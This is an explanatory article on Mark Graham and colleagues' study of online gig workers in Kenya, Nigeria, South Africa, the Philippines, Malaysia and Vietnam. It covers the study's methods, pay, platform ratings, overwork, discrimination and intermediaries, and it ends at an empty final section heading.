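# Mark Graham's research on online gig work in Africa and Southeast Asia

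## The promise of online jobs and the study that tested it, 2013–2016

Online gig work is work that people find, deliver and get paid for through an internet platform, without a long-term employment contract. The platform is a company's website that matches clients with workers and sets the rules of their dealings. Because the product is digital, such as a transcript, a logo or a cleaned-up spreadsheet, a worker in Nairobi can serve a client in Toronto, whereas an Uber driver has to be where the passenger is. In the early 2010s governments and donors began promoting this work as a source of jobs for countries that had too few. Between 2014 and 2017 Mark Graham led a study of the people doing it in Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, the Philippines, Malaysia and Vietnam.

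Graham is Professor of Internet Geography at the Oxford Internet Institute, part of the University of Oxford, and studies where in the world people produce information and do digital work. He was the study's principal investigator. His co-investigators were Vili Lehdonvirta, an economic sociologist at the same institute, and Helena Barnard of the Gordon Institute of Business Science at the University of Pretoria. Isis Hjorth, a cultural sociologist, and Alex Wood, a sociologist of labour, did a large share of the research and writing. Wood is first author of the main paper on working conditions.

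### The promise

A bookkeeper in a town with three employers has to take roughly what those three offer, and moving abroad for better pay costs money and usually requires a visa. If she can work over the internet, she can look anywhere for the client who will pay the most. Graham, Lehdonvirta and colleagues, in their 2017 report *The Risks and Rewards of Online Gig Work At the Global Margins*, call this hope "virtual migration" and trace it to the economist John Horton. In *Online labor markets* (2010), Horton wrote mostly about how the owners of such marketplaces set their prices, and discussed the effects on productivity and welfare at the end. Clients gain too, because the worker can charge less than someone in a rich country would and still earn more than at home (Lehdonvirta, Barnard and colleagues, *Online labour markets*, 2014).

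New fibre-optic cables made the idea look practical. East Africa had depended entirely on satellite links until the cables began arriving in 2009. In *Digital labour and development* (2017), Graham, Hjorth and Lehdonvirta cite figures showing that the share of people online in low-income countries rose from under 8% to over a third in ten years.

The World Bank (2015) made the fullest case for online jobs in a report on what it called online outsourcing. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the report through Digital Jobs Africa, its seven-year programme to get young Africans into digital employment. The World Bank called online outsourcing "a promising alternative to traditional employment" and estimated that the industry had grossed about $2 billion in 2013. It forecast $4.8 billion for 2016 and $15–25 billion for 2020. (The 2016 figure included $4.4 billion for freelancing alone, which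 Graham, Hjorth and Lehdonvirta later quoted as the size of the whole market.) Its initial findings showed that full-time online workers in Kenya, Nigeria and India earned at least as much as their peers in ordinary jobs. The World Bank introduced the study with the example of Joan, a 24-year-old Kenyan who had started working online at university and now employed five people, clearing about $800 a month after paying them.

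The number of registered workers was a poor guide to the number of jobs, because registering is easy. The World Bank counted 48 million registered workers in 2013 but considered only 10% of them active. Divided among those 4.8 million people, $2 billion comes to a little over $400 each for the year. The Rockefeller Foundation, publicising the World Bank's report, wrote that the industry could employ at least 30 million registered workers by 2020, which is fewer than the report had counted for 2013.

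The World Bank's staff published the main objections themselves. They warned that the supply of workers was growing faster than demand, and noted that most online freelancers had university degrees, which put the better work out of reach for many of the disadvantaged young people the programmes were meant to help. But they still advised governments to train people, run awareness campaigns and remove regulatory barriers.

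Two governments were already doing much of this. Nigeria's Ministry of Communications Technology launched "Microwork for Job Creation – Naijacloud" in the spring of 2013, with backing from the World Bank and the Rockefeller Foundation. Its workshops introduced thousands of people to five companies, including oDesk and Elance, then two of the big freelancing platforms. People working on Naijacloud told Graham's team that it would let Nigerians cut out middlemen. Malaysia had started its Digital Malaysia strategy in 2012, with a scheme for the poorest 40% of earners. The official target was for 340,000 microworkers to add MYR 2.23 billion (about US$0.5 billion) a year to the economy by 2020. That is roughly MYR 6,560 per worker per year, or US$120 a month, which would help a poor household but is far below the high-income status discussed alongside the strategy.

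Underneath all of these plans lay the assumption that a worker's location no longer matters. Graham's team set out to test that assumption.

### How a job passes through a platform

Most of the large platforms are double auctions, in which both clients and workers can propose jobs and prices. Suppose a podcast producer in Canada wants ten hours of interviews typed up. She writes a description, files it under a category (oDesk had 74) and chooses a fixed price or an hourly rate. She can wait for offers, and can also search workers' profiles, which show details such as country, asking rate and past jobs, and invite the people she likes.

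Interested workers then bid for the job by sending a proposal with a price, and nobody pays them for the time this takes. Joseph, a Nigerian worker quoted in *Good Gig, Bad Gig* (Wood, Graham and colleagues, 2019), said he would see fifty proposals as soon as a job appeared. The client picks one based on price, track record or both. The platform normally classes the chosen worker as an independent contractor, and the client can end the contract at any time without notice.

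The transcriber does the work, usually at home, and sends it back over the internet. The two platforms that Wood and colleagues studied could monitor workers remotely by tracking keystrokes and mouse movements and taking screenshots, about once every ten minutes by one Kenyan worker's account. Workers often welcomed the monitoring because the platform guaranteed payment for monitored work. The client pays through the platform, which keeps a commission.

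The final step, the rating, matters most for the transcriber's future work. The producer scores the transcriber, and the score feeds into a reputation score that every later client can see. The platform combines this with the worker's history (jobs completed, hours worked, total earnings) and any test results to rank workers in its search results. Graham's team call this algorithmic control, meaning that ratings and automatic ranking steer workers by sending later jobs towards the highly rated. A transcriber with poor scores drops down the list and stops getting work, without a manager having to dismiss her. Newcomers start with no score, and workers can't transfer a score from one platform to another.

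Some smaller platforms are one-sided, meaning only clients or only workers can post jobs and name prices. On others, the company assigns tasks by fixed rules, often within a single service such as transcription.

### Why "microwork" was the wrong word

The study began under the title *Microwork and Virtual Production Networks in Sub-Saharan Africa and Southeast Asia*, which is still its name on the Oxford Internet Institute's website. Microwork is online gig work split into the smallest tasks, such as labelling an image, which take seconds or minutes each. Nigeria and Malaysia also used the word for their programmes.

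The term "microwork" did not fit what the researchers found. Most of the people they interviewed were freelancers who wrote articles, entered data, transcribed recordings or worked as virtual assistants (remote secretaries), and many did several of these at once. Even small tasks were not always organised as microwork. Kim-Ly, in Vietnam, labelled images and ranked search results, but in eight-hour shifts on an hourly contract with one multinational. In *Digital labour and development*, Graham and colleagues set the term aside because not all the work is "micro". They also rejected "crowdwork" because it also covers unpaid activity such as editing Wikipedia.

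The World Bank estimated that freelancing grossed about $1.9 billion in 2013, more than ten times as much as microwork. The best-known microwork site, Amazon Mechanical Turk, was also a poor guide to online work in Africa or Southeast Asia, because most of its workers lived elsewhere. Wood and colleagues cite surveys that put as much as 80% of them in the United States and 16% in India. So the study's results describe people who bid for freelance jobs, and apply only loosely to people who label images piece by piece.

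### Interviews, a survey and one platform's records

The main funder was Canada's International Development Research Centre, a public body that supports research in developing countries (grant 107384-001). It is the only funder that Graham and colleagues name in the 2017 report, and the project ran on its money from March 2014 to February 2017. Two European Research Council grants appear in the acknowledgements of some of the papers:

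- Grant 335716 belonged to GEONET, Graham's own project on Sub-Saharan Africa's knowledge economy, which has an entry as *Internet Geographies* in CORDIS, the European Union's database of the research it funds. *Digital labour and development* and *Good Gig, Bad Gig* both acknowledge it.
- Grant 639652, which Wood and colleagues add, belonged to the Oxford Internet Institute's *iLabour*, Lehdonvirta's project on the rules and politics of online labour markets.

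The team chose the two regions deliberately for comparison. Southeast Asia was richer than Sub-Saharan Africa but had comparable demographics, and the team estimated that it was three to ten years ahead in connectivity.

To recruit workers for interviews, the researchers posted private tasks on four of the largest platforms and invited workers they had shortlisted by type of work, hourly rate, feedback, gender and similar criteria. They wanted a varied sample, weighted towards low-skilled work. They met people face to face in Manila, Kuala Lumpur, Ho Chi Minh City, Johannesburg, Cape Town, Nairobi and Lagos, so the study offers little evidence about rural workers. They also interviewed 27 other people with a stake in the industry, such as policymakers and platform managers. The worker interviews divide as follows.

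| Country | Graham and colleagues, 2017 report | Wood and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 38 | 29 |
| Nigeria | 23 | 23 |
| South Africa | 19 | 19 |
| Vietnam | 21 | 19 |
| Philippines | 16 | 12 |
| Malaysia | 8 | 5 |
| Total | 125 | 107 |

The survey followed in 2016. The team posted it on two large platforms as a job paying $3 for about half an hour, and personally invited workers to take it. It covered Sub-Saharan Africa and most of Southeast Asia, a wider area than the six interview countries. Of those invited, 30% responded on one platform and 7% on the other. Wood and colleagues state that this was not a probability sample, so its percentages show which experiences were common among respondents, but not precise rates for all online workers.

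The third source was a set of anonymised records of completed projects, which included the price and the countries of the client and worker. Lehdonvirta, Barnard and colleagues say the March 2013 records came from oDesk, which later merged with Elance and became Upwork.

The sample sizes differ between the papers. For the project records, this is because the papers cover different periods. The earlier papers use 61,447 projects from March 2013, while the 2017 report uses 362,220 from March to August. The report doesn't name the platform, but it is very probably oDesk again, since six months at March's pace would give about 369,000 projects.

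Wood and colleagues started with 147 interviewed workers and excluded 40 who had used neither of the two platforms they were analysing, which left 107. They do not explain why their 147 differs from the report's 125. They date the fieldwork to December 2015, two months later than *Digital labour and development* does. That might explain some of the gap, but the report also counts 125, even though its interviews run into 2016.

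Wood and colleagues received 853 survey responses and excluded 174 from people who lived outside the two regions, skipped the questions on job quality or failed an attention check, leaving 679. The 2017 report gives 456 responses without explaining the difference. Both publications give the same two response rates, so the 456 appear to be a smaller subset of the same responses, though this is an inference.

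### Who is missing

These counts matter less than who could get into the samples. The researchers could only invite people they could find, and workers who already have plenty of work often hide their profiles from public search. Graham and colleagues warn that their samples may therefore lean towards less successful workers. The fee probably added to this bias, since $3 for half an hour gives little incentive to a programmer who charges $20 an hour.

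The survey's entry rules had the opposite effect. To be invited, a worker had to have been active in the past two months and to have completed at least five hours of paid work or about five jobs. This excluded anyone who had registered and bid for weeks without winning work, and there were many such people. On one major platform in April 2016, only about one in nine searchable profiles had ever billed an hour or earned a dollar. For the interviews in *Good Gig, Bad Gig*, Wood and colleagues similarly looked for people with at least six months' activity on a platform. The project records contain only completed jobs, so, as Lehdonvirta and colleagues concede, they cannot account for trade that never took place.

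Nobody knows how many busy workers had hidden their profiles, so it is unclear how far the two biases cancel out. The samples are decent for learning what online gig work is like for people who have a foothold in it, and for that purpose the missing high earners are the more serious of the two biases. But the governments of Nigeria and Malaysia needed to know what happens to a person who signs up after a government workshop. For that question, the people who never found a first job matter most, and the survey could not reach them.

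## What workers reported about pay, freedom and strain, 2016–2018

Online gig work was usually an important source of income for people who were established in it. In *Good Gig, Bad Gig*, published online in 2018, Wood and colleagues analysed the answers of 679 workers. Of these, 73% called the income important to their household, and 61% said online work was their main occupation. Most felt free to do the work in their own way, but more than half also said they lost sleep. Much of the article is an attempt to explain how the same kind of job could lead to both freedom and lost sleep.

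### What the work paid

Respondents paid in US dollars earned an average of $165 a week from online work. Wood and colleagues excluded seven people who reported $2,000 or more, but the standard deviation, which measures how widely earnings spread around the average, was still $209. Since earnings can't fall below zero, a spread that wide means a minority of high earners pulled the average up. The typical respondent probably earned less than $165.

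That money also had to cover a lot of unpaid time. Wood, Graham and colleagues (2019) report in *Networked but Commodified* that respondents spent an average of 16 hours a week browsing, reading about and applying for jobs. This was 39% of the time they gave to online work, so the whole working week came to about 41 hours (16 divided by 0.39), and clients paid for about 25 of them. On those figures, $165 works out to $6.60 per paid hour, or about $4 per hour worked. These rates are only illustrative because they combine averages, and a person who earned $165 did not necessarily search for 16 hours. They also leave out training. In the same paper, 93% of respondents said they had learned new skills, and the interviewees had almost always taught themselves, unpaid.

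Southeast Asian workers earned an average of $181 a week and African workers $150. Wood and colleagues relate this gap to skill. Among the Southeast Asians, 47% mainly did medium- or high-skilled tasks, compared with 33% of the Africans, and this work paid $44 a week more than low-skilled work. But that 14-point difference would account for only about $6 of the $31 gap. Weaker demand for African workers, which the article mentions in another context, may explain some of the rest.

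The gaps within low-skilled work were much larger. A low-skilled worker at the 90th percentile earned 19 times as much in a week as one at the 10th. Skill can't explain much of this, and Wood and colleagues attribute it to reputation, because their interviewees said work went to people with long records and high scores. That is plausible, but the figures are for weekly income, so some of the gap must come from differences in hours worked. James, a Kenyan who did research and data entry, worked 78 hours a week at $3.50 an hour. He earned $273 a week, far above the average, though his hourly rate was little more than half of $6.60.

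Most interviewees earned enough to avoid material hardship. Angel, a Filipina quoted by Graham and colleagues, could rent an apartment and buy her children's milk without help. But some workers earned less than their country's minimum wage, and a handful lived on about $58 a month, which the article gives as the global poverty line. Only a few could pay for private health insurance. Most of the others had no access to healthcare, since few of the six countries had a working public health service.

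### Ratings in place of a supervisor

Much of what sociologists knew about computers and control at work came from call centres, where software measures each worker's performance in detail, managers monitor workers without telling them, and supervisors pressure anyone who falls behind. This is a form of Taylorism, which divides work into small measured steps and controls each one. In 1998 Fernie and Metcalf, at the London School of Economics, described the call centre as an "electronic sweatshop", where people worked intensely and had little say in how they did their jobs.

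Platforms monitor workers with tools such as screenshots and keystroke counts, but workers got round them easily. Simon, in Kenya, waited for each screenshot and then had about nine minutes to himself. Nicole, in the Philippines, plugged her laptop into her television and watched YouTube there, because the software captured only the main screen.

Ratings controlled people far more effectively. Clients score work once it is finished, whereas a supervisor intervenes while it is going on. A client in Toronto rates the transcript he receives from a transcriber in Nairobi without seeing when she starts, which recording she does first or how often she stops for tea. Wood and colleagues therefore argue that algorithmic control leaves people free in how they work, provided that the result satisfies the client. They add that much of the work is too varied to standardise, and that strict rules would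 probably make it worse.

The survey fits this account. Of the respondents, 74% could choose or change their methods and 72% the order of their tasks. Their work also demanded some thought, as 62% said it involved unforeseen problems and 57% said it involved complex ones. Judging by the interviews, only people doing data entry found the work unavoidably boring.

Men were more likely than women to report solving complex problems (64% against 41%). Half the men did medium- or high-skilled tasks, compared with a quarter of the women, which Wood and colleagues see as a sign that the division of labour between men and women shapes job quality. But the skill level of the tasks explains little of the gap in complex problem-solving. Even among people doing low-skilled work, 54% reported solving complex problems, only eight points fewer than among people doing highly skilled work. With a difference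 that small, the men's larger share of skilled tasks would account for about two of the 23 points between the sexes, and the article does not explain the rest.

The workers had a good deal of autonomy but were under heavy pressure. Wood and colleagues reject the label "electronic sweatshop" because it describes people with no autonomy. The label does describe the pressure accurately.

### Why people with no boss overworked

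Of the respondents, 54% had to work very fast, 60% had tight deadlines, and 22% said the work caused them pain. Direct demands from clients set the pace for 80%, so a worker who could decide how to write an article might still have no say over when it was due.

Wood and colleagues trace this pressure to competition. A worker who raises her price risks losing the job to rivals all over the world, but she can earn more by completing more jobs, which means doing each one faster. She also needs several clients in case one disappears, each with a deadline. Kevin, a Kenyan transcriber, said he could only relax about money with ten clients, but then had to wonder whether he could satisfy them all. He could keep up with three, but would have nothing if they vanished. Bidding adds to the strain because workers promise shorter deadlines to beat their competitors, and then have to meet them.

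All of this stems from workers' weak bargaining power, meaning their limited ability to get better pay or terms from clients. Of the respondents, 44% felt easily replaceable and 30% did not. Africans were slightly worse off than Southeast Asians. The share working at very high speed was 6 percentage points higher among Africans, and the share working to tight deadlines was 12 points higher. Wood and colleagues attribute this to lower demand for African workers.

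The same pressure applied to flexible hours. Most clients were in American, British and Australian time zones, and posted jobs and answered messages during their own working day. Anita, in Kenya, first praised the freedom to sleep whenever she wanted, then remembered that most jobs came from overseas, so she had to work in the middle of the night. Olive had a local day job and did around 40 hours of online work at night and on weekends, for a total of about 70 hours a week. When a client offered Simon $3.50 an hour, he was so short of money that he saw no reason not to work 18 hours in a day.

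Of the respondents, 54% lost sleep at night and 28% said they did not. Men were more likely to lose sleep (59%) than women (47%), and Wood and colleagues suggest that housework and childcare kept some women from working at night as much as men did. If so, losing less sleep wasn't much of an advantage for those women, because they would also have missed jobs that clients posted overnight.

The University of Oxford's press release for the article, *Digital gig economy is bad for your wellbeing, new research suggests* (2018), claims more than the survey can show, because the survey covered only online workers. People in shops or call centres in the same cities may have slept just as badly. Graham says in the release that low-skilled workers feel the intensity most because they need a very high number of jobs to make a decent living. Interviewees with strong skills and reputations did describe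 less pressure, which supports his claim, but the article doesn't break down the survey's figures on speed and deadlines by skill.

### Working alone, and mostly untaxed

Working from home saved people long and expensive commutes and let them fit jobs around study or children. Most had no real alternative because they couldn't afford to rent a desk elsewhere. Some were lonely. In the smaller sample of 456 that Graham and colleagues used for the 2017 report, 74% rarely or never communicated face to face with other platform workers. Sarah, in South Africa, missed being able to have coffee with someone.

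*Workers of the Internet unite?*, a companion article based on 658 responses to the same survey, reports that 78% of workers rarely or never met other workers in person, but 58% were in digital contact with them at least once a week. Much of this contact took place in social media groups, where people asked whether a client was a scammer, named clients who paid badly and taught newcomers how to get started. Most groups were limited to one country, and often to one occupation or platform as well.

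Graham and colleagues found that 94% of workers belonged to no union or worker association. In *Workers of the Internet unite?*, 71% were interested in working together to raise their pay, and only 9% were not. But just 22% wanted to organise a union or association, and 44% did not. Many thought of themselves as freelancers or future business owners, and some doubted that a union could achieve anything. Ayub, a Kenyan translator, expected that if freelancers in Nairobi held out for a higher rate, the work would go to Nigeria, Gabon or the Philippines.

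Workers knew little about their clients. In the 2017 report, 10% didn't know their client's name, and 70% wanted to know more about the person they were working for. Even so, Wood and colleagues report in *Networked but Commodified* that workers' longest continuous stretch with a single client averaged seven months.

Few people paid tax on this income. Graham and colleagues found that 34% did not pay income tax on it and 32% weren't sure whether anyone had, so at most a third could say it was paid. In *Networked but Commodified*, only 18% reported having paid any in the past year. The two publications' questions seem to have been worded differently, which may explain the gap. Some of the non-payers may have earned too little to owe anything. Governments that promoted online work were still getting little revenue from it, and most of the clients and platform companies were in richer countries.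 Wood and colleagues connect this to healthcare, since a state that can't tax the work has less money to treat the workers.

### Twenty-four freelancers in India

D'Cruz and Noronha (2016), professors at the Indian Institute of Management in Ahmedabad, reached a more positive conclusion in *Positives outweighing negatives*. In early 2015 they interviewed 24 people by telephone who worked on Elance-oDesk (now Upwork). The platform was the only job for fifteen of them, and the other nine worked on it part-time. Twenty-two had degrees and the other two were students. The full-timers earned between 10,000 and 400,000 rupees a month, or roughly $160 to $6,400 at the time.

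These workers compared online work with the jobs they could get locally, which were bad. One man had worked for an exporter of silk saris, where the manager handed over his wages as if she were lending him money. Another had earned 10,000 to 12,000 rupees a month from local manufacturers and now made three times as much online. Payment was also more certain online if they followed the platform's rules, because the client deposited the money with the platform before work began. A local employer might pay late, pay less than agreed, or not pay at all.

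The drawbacks are nevertheless similar to those in *Good Gig, Bad Gig*. Clients posted jobs between midnight and 3 a.m. Indian time, and early bids had an advantage, so workers stayed up to bid. Rivals undercut each other. Clients had cheated 13 of the 24 out of payment, mostly when the workers were new and had agreed to work outside the platform. Several part-timers found the work too erratic to live on.

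The two studies agree on most of the facts, but D'Cruz and Noronha wanted to know how freelancers judged their work overall, while Wood and colleagues examined its features one by one and did not ask for an overall view. The closest result to an overall view is in *Workers of the Internet unite?*, where 88% of respondents thought that working for themselves was better than formal employment with a company. Many of them would probably have agreed with the Indian freelancers that the positives outweighed the negatives.

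The studies differ on isolation. Only two of the Indian full-timers minded it, and the others said they had family and friends for company. Recruitment may partly explain the difference. D'Cruz and Noronha found people through social networks, blogs and personal testimonies; about 70 replied and 24 completed the process. That method probably favoured people who were doing well and liked talking about it, while Graham's team probably reached too few successful workers.

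They also disagree about why some workers do better than others. The Indian full-timers thought the platform rewarded merit alone, and D'Cruz and Noronha put part-timers' troubles down partly to personality and limited effort. Wood and colleagues emphasise bargaining power, which is the stronger explanation here. D'Cruz and Noronha themselves report that part-timers had less time to watch for jobs at night, so they won fewer, collected fewer ratings and became less likely to win more. A hard-working person with a day job could easily get stuck this way.

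The positive assessment also depended on the standard used. In *Partially Empowering but not Decent?*, D'Cruz (2017) returned to four full-time workers from the same interviews and measured their work against the International Labour Organization's idea of decent work, which covers employment, rights, social protection and a collective voice. She still found some empowerment, such as in income and career development, but the work fell short in all four areas. In a later chapter, D'Cruz and Noronha (2019) describe the views of Indian online freelancers as mixed.

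## The case against online work as a route to development, 2017–2019

The Indian freelancers often found online work better than the jobs they could get locally. Governments and donors had promised that it would also bring development to places short of good jobs. In *Digital labour and development*, Graham and colleagues argue that online work offers no straightforward route to development for most workers. They raise four concerns: workers have little bargaining power, clients discriminate against some of them, intermediaries take part of their pay, and few get the chance to move up to better work.

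For each concern, Graham and his colleagues describe the corresponding hope, then cite interviews for and against it. They chose these cases as illustrations and left later research to establish how common each problem is. Most of the numbers come from the team's other publications, and some are more favourable to the platforms.

### Bargaining power

Online work was supposed to let people sell their skills to whoever in the world would pay the most, and Arvin managed to do so. He taught mathematics and computer science at a university in Manila until low pay and a long commute wore him down. In 2011 he began doing search engine optimisation (writing and adjusting web pages so that they rank higher in search results) for American clients at $4 an hour. He later specialised in computer games, his hobby, and earned about $600 a month, almost three times his university salary, for 25 to 30 hours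 of work a week.

But clients can also shop around for the cheapest labour. Kim-Ly, the image labeller in Vietnam, had left a bank job for an online contract at $8 an hour, four times her old salary. The client cut the rate to $6, explaining that the Vietnamese part of the project was going badly, and then closed the contract without warning. She had no other clients, struggled to find one, and accepted $4 an hour for data entry. A year later she still felt she couldn't ask for more, because she thought only outstanding workers could.

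Other workers cut their prices without any client asking. Tala, a virtual assistant in the Philippines, went from $8 to $4 and then to $3.50 because she was getting few invitations. Nu, a Vietnamese software tester, checked the bids of freelancers in other countries, such as the Philippines, so that she could ask for less. Graham and colleagues describe a "race to the bottom", but these are individual stories, and the article has no figures showing that pay fell across a platform. If $8 was four times Kim-Ly's bank pay, then even $4 was about twice as much, assuming similar hours.

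The number of people looking for work is better evidence of weak bargaining power. In their 2017 report, Graham and colleagues give the number of publicly searchable profiles on one major platform on 7 April 2016, and the number of those that had ever billed an hour or earned a dollar. The last column is the ratio of the two.

| Country | Visible profiles | Had ever earned | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
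| World | 1,775,500 | 198,900 | 11% |
| Philippines | 221,100 | 32,800 | 15% |
| Vietnam | 7,700 | 1,000 | 13% |
| South Africa | 10,200 | 800 | 8% |
| Kenya | 21,700 | 1,500 | 7% |
| Malaysia | 11,900 | 500 | 4% |
| Nigeria | 7,000 | 200 | 3% |

Graham and colleagues treat every profile without earnings, almost 1.6 million people, as oversupply. This is too simple, because some of those people had probably signed up out of curiosity and never bid, and others may have registered the day before. The count also leaves out busy workers who had hidden their profiles, so the real success rate was higher. But it includes as a success anyone who had earned a dollar two years earlier and nothing since. The table also lacks the number of jobs on offer, so it can't show how far supply exceeded demand.

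Even so, a visible profile from the Philippines was about five times as likely as one from Nigeria to have any earnings. Nigeria's workshops may have left many unused accounts, but that would mean the workshops produced few earners.

### Getting in, and hiding where you live

Platforms can also provide work for people whom local employers turn away. Graham and colleagues met migrants in Malaysia and South Africa who had no permit to work there and saw online work as their only option. Jean, a Filipina in her late twenties, had left university when she became pregnant. She applied to call centres and similar firms for seven years without getting an interview, because she had no degree. A transcription contract in 2012 was her first professional work since her teens.

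Ellie, who lived in South Africa, lost her administrative job at 42. Her husband's business went bankrupt at about the same time, and the resulting debts put her on a blacklist that barred her from handling financial data. After four years without work, she began writing blog posts for $1.50 to $2.50 each, and made $400 to $600 a month working about 25 hours a week. At the middle of those ranges, she would have written about 250 posts a month, or one every 26 minutes. She earned less per hour than in her old job, but had no offers of local work.

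Other workers found that they could get work only if they concealed where they were. One client wrote in an advertisement that South Asians should not apply. William, a 26-year-old writer from the Nairobi slums, often changed the location on his profile, and many of his clients believed he lived in Australia. (The 2017 report gives a nearly identical account of Moses, a translator, who is almost certainly the same man.) Tatiana, a Cameroonian in Johannesburg, never sent her CV with an application because she expected clients to assume that Africans were poor and barely literate.

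Economists distinguish two reasons a client might treat these workers worse. In statistical discrimination, the client knows little about the individual and judges them by the supposed average of their group. In taste-based discrimination, the client treats members of the group worse regardless of what the client knows about their individual ability. A good track record can overcome statistical discrimination because it supplies the missing information, but it won't sway a client who doesn't want to hire Kenyans.

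### A test on 10,067 projects

Lehdonvirta, Kässi and colleagues (2018), in *The Global Platform Economy*, looked for signs of statistical discrimination in six months of one platform's records from 2013. To compare like with like, they kept only writing and graphic design jobs that American and Canadian clients had paid for by the hour. This left 4,927 writing projects and 5,140 design projects. They then ran a regression, which estimates how pay varies with each factor while holding the others constant:

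log(hourly pay) = constant + *a* × log(local wage) + *b* × log(applicants) + *c* × experience + *d* × rating + *e* × skill tests + *f* × English + error

The local wage is the average hourly wage in the worker's country in 2008. Experience is the number of projects the worker has completed on the platform, and the rating is the average score from clients, out of five. The skill test variable is the number of tests the worker has taken and published, and the English variable is the worker's own assessment of their English.

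The estimate for *a* was 0.32 in writing and 0.26 in design. Online pay and local wages are both in logarithms, so a 10% higher local wage goes with roughly 3% higher pay online. If wages in one country are ten times those in another, writers in the higher-wage country earn about twice as much online. Lehdonvirta and colleagues mistakenly interpret the estimates as 32 and 26 cents of extra online pay for each extra dollar of local wages.

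A worker's location still mattered online, contrary to the assumption behind the government programmes, but much less than it did offline. Lower pay in poor countries is not proof of discrimination, because people with badly paid local alternatives will accept less for online work.

Competition had a modest effect on pay, which was about 6% lower when the number of applicants for a job doubled. Oversupply may therefore have hurt workers more by leaving them without work than by lowering their pay for the jobs they won.

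For the other factors, the percentages below show how much higher pay was for a worker one standard deviation above another.

| Factor | Writing | Graphic design |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | 13% (81 projects) | 6% (111 projects) |
| Client rating | 9% (0.85 points) | 6% (0.71 points) |
| Skill tests | 7% (6 tests) | 2% (5 tests) |
| English | 5% | 4% |

Lehdonvirta and colleagues let the effect of each signal vary with the local wage to test whether the signals helped workers from poorer countries more. All four did in writing jobs, but only experience did in design jobs, where a better rating raised pay by about the same percentage everywhere.

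Filipino writers earned an average of $6.20 an hour, and extra experience raised their pay by 16%. American writers earned $19.50 and gained 7%. These gains match the estimates for one standard deviation of experience, or about 81 projects, although the article attributes them to a single additional project. The Americans gained more in dollars ($1.37 an hour, against 99 cents), so experience narrowed the pay gap only in relative terms. Lehdonvirta and colleagues calculate that a worker from the poorest country would need about a thousand projects to earn the same rate as one from the richest, while the average writing job in their sample went to someone who had completed 62 projects.

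This pattern fits statistical discrimination. A long record helped Filipinos more than Americans, which should not have happened if clients simply disliked hiring Filipinos. A Nigerian programmer with almost 250 five-star jobs told the researchers that clients now wrote to him about his programming and didn't mention his nationality. The 2017 report draws the same conclusion from the project records. It adds that taste-based discrimination did not seem prominent, though the team could not rule it out.

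The test would have missed some discrimination, because a client who refused to consider South Asians would appear in the records only as someone who hired a person from elsewhere. The gap could also narrow with experience even if nobody discriminated, because a beginner in Manila has to set her price with local wages in mind, while an experienced worker can choose between foreign clients.

Even so, the results of *The Global Platform Economy*, three of whose five authors also wrote *Digital labour and development*, complicate the critique. One person in Lagos can't afford to build a reputation abroad as a large outsourcing firm can, but the platform gives her a record that foreign clients can see and mostly trust. The ratings that keep workers under pressure are therefore also one of their best defences against prejudice. However, ratings help only after a worker's first job, and most of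 the workers with visible profiles in the 2016 count had never been hired.

### The job that came back for $3.50

Another hope was that platforms would cut out middlemen. Tran, a software developer in Ho Chi Minh City, had earned at most $25,000 a year at a Swiss company there. In 2014 he made $40,000 by working directly for clients abroad. Once he and his clients trusted each other, they cut out the platform too, which saved its commission.

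Dalale, a 26-year-old Mauritian studying for a master's degree in Kuala Lumpur, wrote articles for search engine optimisation. She once bid $15 for a job that the client had listed at $50. Another freelancer won it for $23 and then offered it to Dalale for $3.50. If the client had hired her directly, the client would have saved $8 and she would have earned $11.50 more. Instead, the intermediary kept $19.50, or 85% of the price, before the platform's commission.

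The 2017 report tells what is probably the same story about Maya, a Malaysian who bid $25, lost to someone asking $75 and got an offer of $7.50. Maya is also 26, studying for a master's degree and writing for search engines, and the listed price is again $50. Neither publication explains the differences between the accounts, so the exact prices deserve little weight.

Some workers with strong reputations win jobs and pass them to others for less pay, a practice the team call re-outsourcing. The intermediary gets the credit for the finished job and so becomes even more likely to win the next one. Online work had ended seven years of rejections for Jean, but she got most of her transcription work from these intermediaries. They paid her a small fraction of what they received and wanted the work back in two to four hours, whereas ordinary clients allowed days.

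Intermediaries can earn some of their share by splitting up large jobs, checking quality and taking responsibility for the deadline. In *Do platforms connect clients directly to providers?* (2015), an Oxford Internet Institute blog post on early findings, the team attributed the new hierarchies partly to this need for coordination and partly to incentives that the platforms had accidentally created, such as the value of a five-star rating.

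For *Networked but Commodified*, Wood and colleagues asked 656 workers whether they had re-outsourced anything in the past week, and 33% said they had. 30% had used people they knew or could meet, mostly friends and family. 15% had used a platform, but only about 3% had relied on a platform alone.

Trust explains much of this preference. Bad work by a subcontractor damages the rating of the person who passed it on, and a stranger may secretly contact the client. James, in Kenya, preferred to call a few friends because he could skip the advertising and interviews. But friends could also contact the client. David, a Kenyan transcriber who invited friends to his house to share a job and his internet connection, had previously subcontracted to a friend who wrote to the client to say that David was incapable.

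Wood and colleagues found that some of these arrangements were cooperative, especially within families. Work from a cousin may be the easiest way for a beginner with no score to start. The survey counted the people who passed work on but didn't record what they paid, so it can't show how often re-outsourcing is as lopsided as it was for Dalale. It does suggest that her situation, with a stranger reselling a job on the platform, wasn't typical.

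### Working without the big picture

In development economics, upgrading means moving to more skilled or better-paid functions in a chain of production. A Kenyan who deals directly with a foreign business might learn what it needs and begin to offer more valuable services. Graham and his colleagues give the example of a 27-year-old graduate in Nairobi who had worked as a supermarket cashier for $300 a month, 12 to 14 hours a day, seven days a week. Working online, he found sales contacts and traded currencies for a client, and he now felt ready to trade with his own money.

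This is a weak example of success, since he hadn't yet tried currency trading and could easily lose money at it. Tran and Arvin did better, but they brought skills from elsewhere. Tran had learned to build mobile apps at the Swiss company, and Arvin had taught computer science.

Many clients told workers almost nothing about the purpose of a task. Mindo, who entered data in the Philippines, didn't know what kind of online shop his client ran. They had discussed only how to do the work and what the client wanted back. Nu said that clients with a big project showed her only a small piece of it and wouldn't answer her questions. Workers who don't know what a client will do with their work can hardly suggest a better way of doing it or offer to take on the next stage. An intermediary makes this worse because the worker can't even ask the client, which Dalale said made her articles harder to write.

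Workers also did jobs well below their qualifications. Kim-Ly had a degree in economics and two years' experience at a bank, but could only find data entry work. William complained that clients didn't care what he knew.

Upgrading is the least developed of the four concerns Graham and colleagues raise, and they acknowledge that a full analysis of it had still to be done. Nearly all the workers in the survey said they had learned new skills, but interviews at a single point in a person's career can't show whether those skills led to better jobs. The clearest examples of upgrading in the article are the intermediaries, who had moved from doing the work to managing it. Only so many workers can become intermediaries, and those who did made their money partly by paying other workers less.

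### Whether poor work is better than none

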